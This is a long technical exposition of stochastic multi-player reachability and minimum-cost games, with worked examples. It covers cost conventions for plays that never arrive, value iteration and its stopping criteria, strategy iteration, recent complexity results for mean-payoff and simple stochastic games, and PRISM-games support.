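A *stochastic multi-player game* has a finite set of states, each belonging to one player. The owner of state s picks one of the *actions* available there, and action a leads to state s′ with probability p(s, a, s′). For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. The games in the earlier sections are the special case where every action has only one possible outcome. *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) describes the same games with separate chance states, which the token passes through after each player's choice.

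Each player i incurs a non-negative cost c(s, a) for action a in state s, whatever the outcome. Chen and colleagues attach costs to states instead of actions, but adding a state for each action gives the same result.

A strategy may depend on the whole history, including past random outcomes, and may include random choices. Once every player has a strategy, each history has a definite probability, and these probabilities determine player i's expected cost.

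The coalition game of player i has the same form as before, with the probabilities unchanged. The value of a state is the lowest expected cost that player i can get arbitrarily close to guaranteeing. A later theorem of Martin's, which covers games with chance, shows that these games are determined too.

### What does it cost never to arrive?

Chen and colleagues offer three conventions for plays that never reach the target.

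| Convention | Cost of a play that never arrives | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| infinity | ∞ | the time an algorithm takes to finish |
| accumulated | the sum of all costs along the play | the energy a device uses, whether or not it finishes |
| zero | 0 | a bonus that is paid only on completion |

The infinity convention is the one that matches minimum-cost reachability. It is strict, because any nonzero probability of never reaching the target makes the expected cost infinite.

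The choice of convention can change the best plan. In an example from Šimaitis's doctoral thesis, also titled *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (2013), two players want to complete a task that a third player can obstruct. They can start an attempt reliably at a cost of 50, or at a cost of 5 with a 0.2 probability of failure, which ends the game. If the third player obstructs an attempt that has started, the two players complete the task with probability 1/2 and have to start again with probability 1/2.

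The reliable method needs two attempts on average, so its expected cost is 100. For the cheap method, the expected accumulated cost E satisfies E = 5 + 0.8 · ½ · E, which gives E = 25/3, or about 8.33. The players should therefore use the cheap method under the accumulated convention. But it completes the task in only two thirds of plays, so its cost is infinite under the infinity convention, and the players should then use the reliable method.

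The zero convention is meant for players who want to collect as much reward as possible. Šimaitis gives the example of a company that pays £1 for each new customer a user refers, but only if the user refers at least 100. The convention makes little sense for a player who minimises cost, since never reaching the target would then have a cost of zero.

### The algorithm for the infinity convention

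If all values are finite, they satisfy the following equations:

- x(t) = 0 for every target state t;
- x(s) = min over actions a of ( c(s, a) + Σ p(s, a, s′) · x(s′) ) if s belongs to the minimiser;
- x(s) = max over actions a of ( c(s, a) + Σ p(s, a, s′) · x(s′) ) if s belongs to the maximiser.

The sum over all possible next states s′ is the average value of the next state. Value iteration from infinity, which works when moves have no random outcomes, can fail here. Suppose the minimiser has a single action, which costs 6 and reaches the target with probability 1/2 but otherwise leaves the token where it is. The equation is x = 6 + ½x, and its finite solution is 12. But if x starts at infinity, 6 + ½x is also infinite, so x never changes. This happens because the minimiser may fail to reach the target however many moves it has.

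The algorithm of Chen and colleagues therefore works in three steps, given here for a minimising player i:

1. Remove every state from which the coalition can keep the probability of reaching the target below 1. These states have infinite value.
2. Replace every zero cost outside the target by some ε > 0. Start from 0 everywhere and iterate with these altered costs until the numbers settle. Call the result y.
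3. Restore the original costs and iterate again, starting from y.

Step 1 needs only the graph, because it depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. The program first builds the attractor of the target as before, except that it counts an action as leading into the attractor if at least one of its outcomes does. From any state left outside, the coalition can avoid the target with certainty.

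The program removes these states, and then every state from which the coalition has some chance of getting the token into a removed state. It also deletes any of the minimiser's remaining actions that might lead to a removed state. The deletions can make the attractor smaller, so the program repeats the procedure until it finds nothing more to remove. From the states that remain, the minimiser can reach the target with probability 1.

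### Why zero costs need special treatment

Take the zero-cost cycle from the section on strategies. The minimiser owns u and v, can move between them for free, and can leave from u to the target at a cost of 3. Both values are 3. The equations are

x(u) = min(3, x(v)), x(v) = x(u).

As in the example in the section on non-negative costs, iteration from 0 stays at 0. This is correct under the accumulated convention, where circling forever costs nothing, but wrong under the infinity convention. Under the infinity convention, the value is again the greatest solution, but now only among finite solutions, because assigning infinity to every state except the target also solves the equations in some games, as it does for x = 6 + ½x.

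With ε = 1, moving between u and v costs 1 in step 2, and the algorithm runs as follows:

| Step | Round | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, altered costs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, original costs | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Any positive ε eventually gives the correct values, but its size affects the running time. With ε = 0.001, the numbers rise by only 0.001 per round, and step 2 takes about 3,000 rounds. A larger ε can shorten step 2, but y may then be further above the true values, leaving more to correct in step 3.

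When there is only one player, a program can avoid this detour by merging states within *end components*, which are sets of states where play can stay forever if the player chooses suitable actions. If moving around inside an end component has zero cost, a single minimiser can go to whichever exit is best, so all the states in it have the same value. Merging them into one state removes the cycle. Chen and colleagues note that this method does not extend efficiently to games.

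The reason is that, with two players, the states of an end component may have different values, and whether they do can depend on the values that the program is trying to compute (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023, *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*). Suppose v now belongs to the maximiser and has an exit to the target at a cost of 3, while the minimiser's exit from u costs 2. Then u has value 2 and v has value 3, so merging them would be a mistake.

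If the minimiser's exit costs 5 instead, both values are 5, and merging would be harmless. The maximiser can keep returning the token to u at zero cost, so the minimiser eventually has to take its own exit. Under the accumulated convention, both values are 3, because the maximiser would gain nothing by staying in the cycle and so has to leave.

### Why the algorithm ends at the right values

In step 2, every move before the target has a positive cost. A play that never reaches the target therefore accumulates infinite cost, so the accumulated and infinity conventions give it the same cost. Iteration from 0 is correct for the accumulated convention, so y contains the values of the altered game. Raising costs cannot lower a value, so no entry of y is below the true value. The entries are finite because, after step 1, the minimiser has a memoryless strategy that reaches the target in a finite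 expected number of moves.

Chen and colleagues prove that step 3 then converges to the true values. After k rounds, the number at s is the value of a game in which the players make at most k moves at the original costs. If the token hasn't reached the target by then, a final cost of y(s′) is added, where s′ is the current state. Since y(s′) is at least the true value of s′, the number at s never falls below the true value of s.

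To see that it comes arbitrarily close, let the minimiser follow an optimal memoryless strategy for the original game. Whatever the coalition does, the probability that the token has not reached the target after k moves tends to 0 as k grows. The final charge adds at most this probability times the largest entry of y, so its contribution also tends to 0.

These results hold for iterations that run to the limit. A program has to stop earlier, and the next section covers the errors this can cause.

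### The triangle with an unreliable exit

Suppose that in the three-player example, player 1's move from a to t succeeds only with probability 1/2, and otherwise the token stays at a. Each attempt has the same costs as the old edge, 6 for player 1 and 2 for each of the others. Nothing else changes.

Step 1 removes no states from player 1's coalition game. Player 1 can keep trying to leave from a, and the probability that the first k attempts all fail is only 1/2ᵏ. The equations are

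x(a) = min(6 + ½x(a), 1 + x(b)), x(b) = max(2, 1 + x(c)), x(c) = max(3, 1 + x(a)).

If player 1 always tries to leave, x(a) = 6 + ½x(a), so x(a) = 12. Then x(c) = 1 + 12 = 13 and x(b) = 1 + 13 = 14. Passing the token from a to b would cost 1 + 14 = 15, so trying to leave is player 1's best choice.

No cost is zero, so step 2 changes nothing, and iteration from 0 already converges to the values:

| Round | a | b | c | Better action at a |
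|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | pass |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | pass |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | pass |
| 9 | 10.5 | 10 | 10 | try to leave |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 11.5 | pass |
| 11 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 12 | try to leave |
| 15 | 11.969 | 13.875 | 12.938 | try to leave |
| 20 | 11.999 | 13.996 | 12.998 | try to leave |

From round 11 on, the distance from a's number to 12 halves every round but never reaches 0. Without chance, the numbers reached the exact values after three rounds.

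The table also shows that a strategy read off too early can fail. In rounds 1 to 8 and in round 10, passing the token looks better for player 1, but if player 1 always passed, the coalition could keep the token circling forever.

The value 12 is an average. Half of all plays that start at a cost player 1 only 6, but one in eight costs 24 or more because the first three attempts all fail. The cost of a play has no upper bound. If player 1 has a hard budget, it should use a different measure, such as the probability of reaching the target before the budget runs out. Chen and colleagues also give a method for computing such probabilities.

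The values for players 2 and 3 stay the same:

| Coalition game of | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| player 1 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| player 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| player 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In both players 2 and 3's games, the coalition controls a and can pass the token to b for a total of 1 + 5 = 6. Trying to leave from a instead gives 2 + ½ · 6 = 5, which is worse for a maximiser. If the exit succeeded with a probability below 1/3, the coalition would keep trying to leave from a, because repeated attempts would cost players 2 and 3 more than 2 · 3 = 6 on average.

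### Strategies that need no memory

Under the infinity and accumulated conventions, both sides have optimal strategies that are memoryless and deterministic. The argument for the infinity convention again tracks the sum of the running total and the value of the current state.

If the maximiser always takes an action that attains the maximum in its equation, the expected sum of the cost so far and the current state's value never falls. If the token might never reach the target, the expected cost is infinite, which is the maximiser's best result. If the token reaches the target with probability 1, the value part of the sum tends to 0, so the expected total cost is at least the value of the starting state. Any choice among the maximiser's best actions is therefore optimal when values are finite. At a state of infinite value, the maximiser needs a strategy that keeps the probability of reaching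 the target below 1, and a memoryless one is enough.

If the minimiser always takes a best action, the expected sum never rises, so the expected running total never exceeds the starting value. But the minimiser must also ensure that the token reaches the target with probability 1 against every strategy of the coalition. Otherwise the token can get stuck in a zero-cost cycle, as described earlier.

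Under the accumulated convention, the maximiser has the extra duty of choosing among its best actions so that the token reaches a state of value 0 with probability 1. In the cycle where the minimiser's exit costs 5 and the maximiser's costs 3, u and v both have value 3 under this convention. At v, returning the token to u looks worth 3, the same as leaving the cycle, but a maximiser who always returns it gets 0.

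A program can usually meet this extra requirement without a separate calculation. After each round, it should change its choice at a state only if that action is no longer among the best ones. Křetínský and colleagues prove that the strategies chosen this way are optimal from some round onwards, although picking an arbitrary best action may be wrong. Choosing uniformly at random among all the best actions also works. In the zero-cost cycle, the minimiser would then leave from u with probability 1/2 on each visit, so it would reach the target with probability 1, and its cost would still be exactly 3.

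### When rewards count only on arrival

Under the zero convention, memoryless strategies may not be enough. Chen and colleagues show this with a game in which only one player makes choices. On each visit to a state s₀, the player collects a reward of 1 and then either moves to the target, keeping the rewards collected so far, or continues. Continuing returns the token to s₀ with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it to a dead end, where the player loses all the rewards.

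A memoryless player has to move to the target with the same probability q on every visit. Its expected reward is

q / (0.1 + 0.9q)²,

which is highest at q = 1/9, where it equals 25/9, or about 2.78. If the player instead continues on the first eight visits and moves to the target on the ninth, it gets 9 · 0.9⁸, or about 3.87.

Memory helps because the amount at risk grows. A player who has collected k can keep k, or continue once more and then stop, for an expected 0.9(k + 1). Continuing is better while k is below 9. At k = 9 both choices give 9, so waiting for the tenth visit is equally good. Under the other two conventions, past costs are settled and cannot affect the best choice.

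The player never has to remember totals above some bound B. Once it has collected more than B, it should only take actions that give it the best chance of reaching the target, because losing that total would outweigh anything it might still gain. Chen and colleagues compute B by dividing the highest expected accumulated reward by the drop in the probability of reaching the target when the player takes a less safe action once. In the example, continuing forever collects 10 on average. Continuing once lowers the best chance of reaching the target from 1 to 0.9, so B = 10/0.1 = 100, although remembering totals up to 9 is enough. The algorithm then computes a number for each state and each total below B. In the worst case, B is exponential in the size of the game.

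### Negative costs and games that must end

Control theorists had studied games of this kind earlier. In *Stochastic shortest path games*, Patek and Bertsekas (1999) study a minimiser who steers a finite-state system to a terminal state at the lowest expected cost while a maximiser interferes. Their model is more general than that of Chen and colleagues because the players may choose from a continuous range of actions, such as all speeds up to a limit, and costs need not be positive.

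Zero and negative costs require other assumptions. *Should Sports Professionals Consider Their Adversary's Strategy?* (2023), which applies stochastic shortest path games to match play in golf, notes that expected cost is well defined only if the players cannot loop forever while accumulating negative cost. It uses a version of these games with *inevitable termination*, in which play ends with probability 1 whatever the two sides do. Kwiatkowska calls games with this property *stopping games* and uses them to avoid infinite accumulation of rewards, which may be negative in her definition.

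If play always ends at the target, the three conventions agree, because plays that never arrive have probability 0. The equations then have only one solution, so value iteration converges to it from any finite starting point. Both sides can choose best actions without taking special care to reach the target.

Inevitable termination can even remove the minimiser's need for memory. In the two-vertex example with negative costs, the maximiser could end the game from v₁ at a cost of −W or return the token to v₂ at a cost of −1. The minimiser had to count its visits to v₂ so that it could eventually move to the target. Let W = 10, and suppose that whenever the maximiser returns the token, it lands on the target by accident with probability 0.01. The equations become

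x(v₁) = max(−10, −1 + 0.99 · x(v₂)), x(v₂) = min(x(v₁), 0).

Both values are still −10, since returning the token would give the maximiser only −1 − 9.9 = −10.9. But the minimiser no longer needs to count and can always move from v₂ to v₁. If the maximiser always returns the token, an accident ends the game after 100 returns on average, at an expected cost of −100.

Discounted games are also of this kind. If each move reduces the weight of all later costs by 10%, the expected cost is the same as if the game ended with probability 0.1 after every move.

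The hard case is a game with chance and negative costs in which play may go on forever. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues does not cover it because step 2 relies on the costs of endless play adding up to infinity, whereas a cycle with a negative total drives the cost down without limit. Křetínský and colleagues also restrict themselves to non-negative rewards, because sums of positive and negative rewards may fail to converge. Brihaye and colleagues, crediting Strauch, note that value iteration can miss the true value when costs have arbitrary signs, even with a single player. Their algorithm for negative costs works only without chance. Monmege and colleagues let the players choose at random in games with negative costs, but each move has a fixed outcome. None of these works gives a general method for the combined problem.

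## How accurate are the computed values, and how hard is it to compute them exactly?

When moves have random outcomes, value iteration may approach the values forever without reaching them, so a program has to stop early. Traditionally, it stops once a round changes no number by more than a small threshold. This gives no bound on the error, but a program can get one by approaching the values from above as well as from below. Other methods find the values exactly. For decades, it was unknown whether any method could always do so in polynomial time, but results from autumn 2026 show that one can.

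### When a small change hides a large error

Suppose the minimiser has a single action, which costs 0.0005, reaches the target with probability 0.0001 and otherwise leaves the token where it is. The value is 0.0005/0.0001 = 5. Value iteration from 0 gives 0.0005 after one round, so a program with a threshold of 0.001 stops there and returns 0.0005.

Lowering the threshold reduces the error only in proportion. With a threshold of one millionth, the program runs for about 62,000 rounds, and its result is still about 0.01 too low, which is 10,000 times the threshold. Measuring the change as a percentage doesn't solve the problem either. A threshold of 0.1% stops the program after about 950 rounds, with a result of roughly 0.455.

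The factor of 10,000 comes from the *contraction gap* of the update. An update F is a contraction with gap γ if applying it to any two lists of numbers multiplies the largest difference between them by at most 1 − γ. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, give the standard inequality:

largest error of x ≤ (largest difference between F(x) and x) / γ.

In the example, γ = 0.0001. If γ is known, a program can use it to choose its threshold, as in discounted games, where the discount factor determines the gap. But many minimum-cost games have no gap, and then the inequality gives no bound.

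Value iteration can converge slowly even if no probability is small. Suppose each coin toss has cost 1 and a player needs twenty heads in a row, which can be modelled with twenty states. The expected cost is 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150. The estimate starts at 0 and rises by at most 1 per round, so value iteration needs more than two million rounds to converge.

The algorithm of Chen, Forejt and colleagues for the infinity convention can also fail if its first phase stops too early. The first phase raises zero costs to ε. The second uses the original costs and is correct only if it starts at or above the true values. In the zero-cost cycle with an exit of cost 3, a program with ε = 0.001 and a stopping threshold of 0.01 ends the first phase after one round, with 0.001 at both states. The second phase changes nothing, because x(u) = min(3, 0.001) = 0.001, so the program returns 0.001 instead of 3.

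### Closing in from both sides

*Bounded value iteration* keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state and applies the same update to both. Raising the inputs of the update never lowers its outputs, so the lower bound never rises above the value and the upper bound never falls below it. The program stops when the two bounds are close enough in every state.

In player 1's game on the triangle with the unreliable exit, the values are 12 at a and 14 at b. The lower bounds start from 0, and the upper bounds from 20 at a, 22 at b and 21 at c.

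| Round | a: lower | a: upper | b: lower | b: upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| 5 | 6 | 12.25 | 7 | 15 |
| 10 | 11 | 12.008 | 11 | 14.031 |
| 15 | 11.969 | 12.000 | 13.875 | 14.001 |
| 20 | 11.999 | 12.000 | 13.996 | 14.000 |

After round 20 the program can return 13.998 for b and know that the error is at most about 0.002.

The upper bounds must start from numbers that are no lower than the true values. One way to find such numbers is to fix any strategy with which the minimiser is sure to reach the target and compute the highest expected cost that the coalition can force against it. Another is to guess a number for each state and apply one update. If every cost is positive and the update raises none of the guesses, they are all upper bounds. This is because the minimiser can then choose actions so that the cost so far plus the guess at the current state never rises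 in expectation, which keeps its expected cost at or below the guess at the starting state. The numbers 20, 22 and 21 pass this test, since one update turns them into 16, 22 and 21. So do 12.01, 14.03 and 13.02, which a program could get by rounding up the lower bounds late in the run.

Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, which can push a bound past the true value. To guarantee that the bounds are correct, the program must round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

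### Cycles that hold a bound in place

In some games one of the two bounds stops moving too early. Suppose a player wants to reach the target with the highest possible probability. It owns u, where it can move to v or take an exit that succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its opponent owns v, and can return the token to u or take an exit that succeeds with probability 0.6. The equations are

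x(u) = max(0.4, x(v)), x(v) = min(0.6, x(u)).

The opponent does best by always returning the token, so both values are 0.4. The lower bounds rise from 0 to 0.4. The upper bounds start at 1, fall to 0.6 and stay there, because an upper bound of 0.6 at either u or v gives 0.6 again at the other.

The states u and v form an end component. The opponent can keep the token inside it, so the player must eventually leave through an exit it controls or never reach the target. Neither state's value can therefore exceed that of the player's best exit. *Deflating* lowers both upper bounds to that exit's value, computed from the current upper bounds, which is 0.4 here.

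If the opponent's exit succeeds with probability 0.3 instead, the values are 0.4 at u and 0.3 at v, so merging the two states would be a mistake. Deflating is still safe because it only caps both bounds at 0.4, and the ordinary update then lowers the bound at v to 0.3.

Kelmendi and colleagues developed this method in 2018 for the probability of reaching a target. In larger games, the right sets of states to deflate are hard to find because they depend on which exits the opponent prefers. The algorithm estimates these preferences from the current lower bounds and updates them as the bounds improve. A wrong estimate can delay convergence, but the bounds remain correct because the cap is valid for every end component that doesn't contain the target.

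For expected costs under the infinity convention, the lower bound gets stuck instead, staying at 0 in the zero-cost cycle with an exit of cost 3. The repair is also reversed. Staying in the cycle forever has infinite cost, so the program can raise both lower bounds to 3, the cost of the minimiser's cheapest exit.

Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger gave the first stopping criteria of this kind for total rewards and long-run averages in two-player games with chance. One version applies deflation directly to the game. A simpler version fixes the strategies that value iteration currently produces and computes bounds for the remaining one-player problems. In 2025, Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger extended bounded value iteration to reachability games in which both sides move simultaneously.

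### Exact methods

*Strategy iteration*, the strategy improvement described earlier, avoids the stopping problem. In games with chance, it can improve the minimiser's strategy if it starts from a memoryless one that is sure to reach the target. The program computes the coalition's best reply to each strategy exactly, for instance by linear programming. Every switch lowers some cost and raises none, so no strategy can occur twice. Since there are finitely many strategies, the program ends at the exact values if it uses exact arithmetic.

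In the triangle with the unreliable exit, suppose player 1 starts with the strategy of always trying to leave. The coalition's best reply gives costs of 12, 14 and 13 at a, b and c. Passing the token from a would cost 15, so the program stops after evaluating one strategy. Always passing would be an invalid start because the token might never arrive. The game with twenty heads contains no choices, so strategy iteration solves one system of twenty linear equations, while value iteration needs millions of rounds.

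Quadratic programming, an approach that goes back to Anne Condon's work on these games, turns the equations into an optimisation problem. In player 1's game it looks for numbers that satisfy

- x(a) ≤ 6 + ½x(a) and x(a) ≤ 1 + x(b),
- x(b) ≥ 2 and x(b) ≥ 1 + x(c),
- x(c) ≥ 3 and x(c) ≥ 1 + x(a),

and that minimise

(6 − ½x(a)) · (1 + x(b) − x(a)) + (x(b) − 2) · (x(b) − 1 − x(c)) + (x(c) − 3) · (x(c) − 1 − x(a)).

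Each factor is the slack in one of the constraints, so no product is negative. The sum is 0 exactly when every state has a constraint without slack, which means the numbers solve the original equations. The values 12, 14 and 13 make the sum 0.

However, the sum is not convex, so a solver that only moves downhill can stop where the sum is still positive. Finding the true minimum requires a search that takes much more computation. And when the equations have several solutions, as in a zero-cost cycle, a sum of 0 doesn't guarantee that the solver has found the right one.

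### Why strategy iteration is usually fast

Strategy iteration works very well in practice despite its poor worst-case running time. For discounted games, it takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. If the factor is part of the input, the number of iterations can be exponential in the number of states, even with one player and no random transitions.

In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) use *smoothed analysis* to explain the contrast. An adversary chooses the graph and a cost between −1 and 1 for every edge. Each cost then changes by a small random amount, drawn independently for each edge. They prove that a variant of strategy iteration solves the resulting game in expected polynomial time. The time bound grows as the random changes get smaller.

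An earlier result by Loff and Skomra covered only graphs on which every vertex has the same value, and its running-time bound held only with high probability. An algorithm with such a bound might be fast for 99% of the perturbations and so slow for the rest that its average time is exponential. Restarting doesn't help, because the noise is part of the input and the algorithm can't draw it again. The expected-time bound rules out an exponential average. Loff and Skomra have independently extended their analysis to general graphs.

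The explanation doesn't apply to games with chance. Asadi and colleagues cite a known result that strategy iteration can take more than polynomial time on single-player problems with chance, even after random perturbation.

### Short proofs for both answers

Complexity theorists usually study the yes-or-no question of whether the value of a given state is at most α. For games with chance and non-negative costs, both answers have short proofs. If the answer is yes, the proof is an optimal memoryless strategy for the minimiser. A checker fixes this strategy and computes the coalition's best reply, which takes polynomial time because only one player still has choices. If the answer is no, the proof is an optimal memoryless strategy for the coalition, which can be checked in the same way.

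The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, meaning that yes-answers and no-answers both have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. This makes the problem very unlikely to be NP-complete, because NP and coNP would then be equal, and most complexity theorists believe they are not. It doesn't provide a fast algorithm, since the number of strategies to search can be exponential.

Mean-payoff games have the same property. Both players can achieve the value with memoryless strategies, a theorem that Zwick and Paterson (1996) credit to Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. In minimum-cost games with negative costs and no randomness, the minimiser may need memory, but the list of values and the two strategies that a switching strategy combines are short enough to serve as a proof.

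### How the games are related

A *simple stochastic game*, the kind that Condon studied, has vertices for two players and for chance, but no costs. One player maximises the probability of reaching a target, and the other minimises it.

A mean-payoff game can be rewritten as a simple stochastic game in three steps:

1. Shift and scale all costs so that they lie between 0 and 1.
2. Choose a discount factor β so close to 1 that strategies that are optimal for the discounted total are also optimal for the long-run average.
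3. After every move, let the game stop with probability 1 − β. When it stops, send the token to the target with a probability equal to the cost of the last move, and to a dead end otherwise.

If the moves cost c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, the probability of reaching the target is

(1 − β)(c₀ + βc₁ + β²c₂ + …),

which is the discounted total, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The update for this game has a contraction gap of 1 − β, which can be exponentially small. Value iteration is then exponentially slow, which is why the theory needs other methods.

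In the other direction, simple stochastic games are a special case of mean-payoff games with chance, obtained by putting a loop with reward 1 on the target and setting all other rewards to 0. Andersson and Miltersen proved in 2009 that a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games would give one for discounted and mean-payoff games with chance, and vice versa.

Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024), in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility*, showed that all these games also reduce to semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming in which the unknown is a matrix. So if the games had turned out to be hard, deciding exactly whether a semidefinite program has a solution would have been hard too.

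### Shrinking a box around the values

The values of a discounted game are the only fixed point of its update. If there are d states and all values lie between 0 and 1, the fixed point is in a d-dimensional cube. By 2024, researchers could locate it with a polynomial number of evaluations of the update, but choosing where to evaluate it took exponential time. Feodorov and Haslebacher reduced the total time to subexponential. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) write in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* that this gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games and for mean-payoff games.

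Soleymani and Farina lowered the time to quasipolynomial in October 2026. Their algorithm keeps a cube of side length D that contains the fixed point. Each round, it cuts a slice of thickness D/8 off one of the two opposite faces in each of the d directions. This leaves 7/8 of the side length, so 104 rounds reduce it from 1 to less than a millionth.

The algorithm must not cut off the fixed point. If the fixed point is within D/8 of one face, the slice has to come off the opposite face. If it is further from both faces, either cut is safe. To choose the faces, the algorithm first makes a very weak test:

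1. Take a box, which may have sides of different lengths, and split the directions into narrow and wide ones at the median length.
2. Hold the other coordinates at the centre of the box and solve the problem for the narrow directions alone, then do the same for the wide ones. Each subproblem has at most half as many dimensions.
3. Combine the two solutions into one point x, adjust it to the box and apply the update to it.
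4. If x barely moves, it is close enough to the fixed point and the algorithm is finished. Otherwise, label each face as near or far by comparing its distance from the updated point with half the median length.

These labels are reliable only for faces nearly as close to the fixed point as the nearest face, or nearly as far from it as the farthest. To make the test more reliable, the algorithm repeats it with the faces shifted slightly in many different ways and takes a majority vote. This technique comes from *boosting*, a machine-learning method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. Moving the faces by tiny steps in a fixed order would also work, but would take at least on the order of 1/γ tests. With boosting, the number depends only on log(1/γ), raised to a power that grows with log d.

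The total time to get within ε of the fixed point is at most

(log(1/(γε))) to the power C · log² d

for some constant C. The halving of the dimension accounts for one factor of log d in the exponent and the boosting for the other. The exact values of a simple stochastic game are fractions with denominators of limited size, so a sufficiently close approximation identifies them. The algorithm therefore solves these games exactly in quasipolynomial time, and the known reductions extend the result to discounted and mean-payoff games with and without chance.

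OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for deterministic and stochastic mean-payoff games in the same month. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the release, lists them with algorithms for related games. The preprint on stochastic games gives an algorithm that finds the vertices with a non-negative value in time 2 to the power O(log² L), where L is the input length. The algorithm relies on the fact that raising the inputs of a game's update never lowers its outputs, whereas Soleymani and Farina's method works for any contraction.

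According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the release within days. A paper from late November still cites the one on stochastic mean-payoff games, but the paper's own theorem doesn't depend on that manuscript and is stronger for games with few random positions.

### From quasipolynomial to polynomial

The November paper, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026), proves that a mean-payoff game with k random vertices can be solved exactly in N^O(2ᵏ) operations, where N is roughly the number of vertices and edges. This bound is polynomial when k = 0, so deterministic mean-payoff games now have a polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm returns both values and optimal memoryless strategies.

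The algorithm is even *strongly polynomial*, meaning its number of operations doesn't depend on how large the costs are. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains the distinction for linear programming, where older polynomial methods need more operations when the numbers have more digits. OpenAI found a strongly polynomial method for linear programming in November 2026, and Lu and colleagues adapted part of it to find fixed points.

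The adapted part is a search that evaluates the update at a point x and records only whether each coordinate of the result is higher or lower than in x. In the coordinate where x is furthest from the fixed point, this sign always points towards the fixed point. In the others it may point the wrong way, and it isn't known which coordinate is furthest. The algorithm therefore keeps an enormous set of guesses about where the fixed point lies, gives more weight to guesses that agree with the signs, and uses the weights to choose the next point. Guesses that have agreed with exactly the same signs so far share one entry, so the program never has to list them all.

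To handle chance, Lu and colleagues replace one random vertex at a time with a terminal vertex of unknown value X, then run the algorithm for the smaller game with X as a symbol. Whenever the algorithm compares two expressions, the result depends on whether X is above or below some number y. A separate run with y in place of X determines this by showing whether restoring the random vertex would give a value above or below y. Because each comparison needs its own run, each removal roughly squares the number of operations, which explains the 2ᵏ in the exponent. If the goal is only to reach a target, older algorithms handle chance more efficiently, with running times that grow like 2^O(k) times a polynomial.

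The theorem of Lu and colleagues gives a polynomial running time only for a fixed number of random vertices, but their fixed-point search has no such limit. It takes polynomial time for every update that never increases the largest difference between two lists. Soleymani and Farina had noted in October that a polynomial algorithm for this task would also solve simple stochastic games and stochastic mean-payoff games in polynomial time. Together, the two papers imply that these games can be solved in polynomial time with any number of random vertices. The mathematician Gil Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in turn-based stochastic games among the month's advances, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026).

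These algorithms are not practical in their present form. The bound on the number of evaluations in the fixed-point search grows like d⁶⁰, which is 10⁶⁰ for a game with ten states, where d = 10.

### From long-run averages to minimum costs

The new theorems concern probabilities, discounted totals and long-run averages. They also have a consequence for minimum costs, because Brihaye and colleagues proved a link between values of −∞ and negative mean-payoff values. Finding the vertices of value −∞, and the strategy σ₁ that keeps the total falling there, now takes polynomial time.

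Finite values need one more reduction. To test whether the value of v is below α in a game without chance:

1. Remove the vertices of value +∞.
2. Replace the target's outgoing edge with an edge back to v that costs −α.
3. Compute the mean-payoff value of v in the new game.

The value of v is below α exactly when this mean-payoff value is negative. If the value is below α, the minimiser can make every round trip from v to the target and back cost less than 0, within a bounded number of moves, so the average is negative. If the value is at least α, the maximiser can play its optimal memoryless strategy, which makes every round trip cost at least 0. No other cycle can be negative under this strategy, because the minimiser could repeat it before heading for the target and push the total below the value.

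In the two-vertex example with W = 10, the value of v₂ is −10. In the test for α = −9, the edge from t back to v₂ costs 9. The minimiser always moves from v₂ to v₁, and the maximiser can then return to v₂ directly, which makes a cycle of cost −1, or through t, which makes a cycle of cost 0 − 10 + 9 = −1. Both cycles are negative, so the value is below −9. In the test for α = −10, the edge costs 10 and the cycle through t costs 0, so the value isn't below −10. The minimiser needs a counter in the original game but not in either test.

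With whole-number costs, every finite value lies between −(|V| − 1)W and (|V| − 1)W. Repeatedly halving this range finds a vertex's value after about log₂(2|V|W) tests. Minimum-cost games with negative costs and no chance can therefore be solved in polynomial time, which in theory improves on the pseudo-polynomial bound for value iteration.

The same reduction works with chance if no cost is negative, but the cost of a round trip is then an average. In the triangle with the unreliable exit, a round trip from a costs 12 − α on average when both sides play well, which is negative exactly when α is above 12. The values may be fractions, but their denominators have polynomially many digits, so the search still ends after polynomially many tests. The reduction adds no random vertices, so the bound for a fixed number of them also carries over.

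The smoothed result doesn't transfer so easily, because it assumes independent noise on every edge, whereas the search sets the cost of the return edge to a chosen value. Proving that strategy iteration is fast on slightly perturbed minimum-cost games would need a separate argument.

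## What do PRISM and its extension PRISM-games support?

PRISM is a free program for analysing systems with random behaviour. It cannot solve coalition games, because its models have no opposing players. PRISM-games, a separate program built on PRISM, adds these players and computes the value of each coalition game and a strategy from a short text file. It accepts random moves but generally not negative costs, and its answers are approximate.

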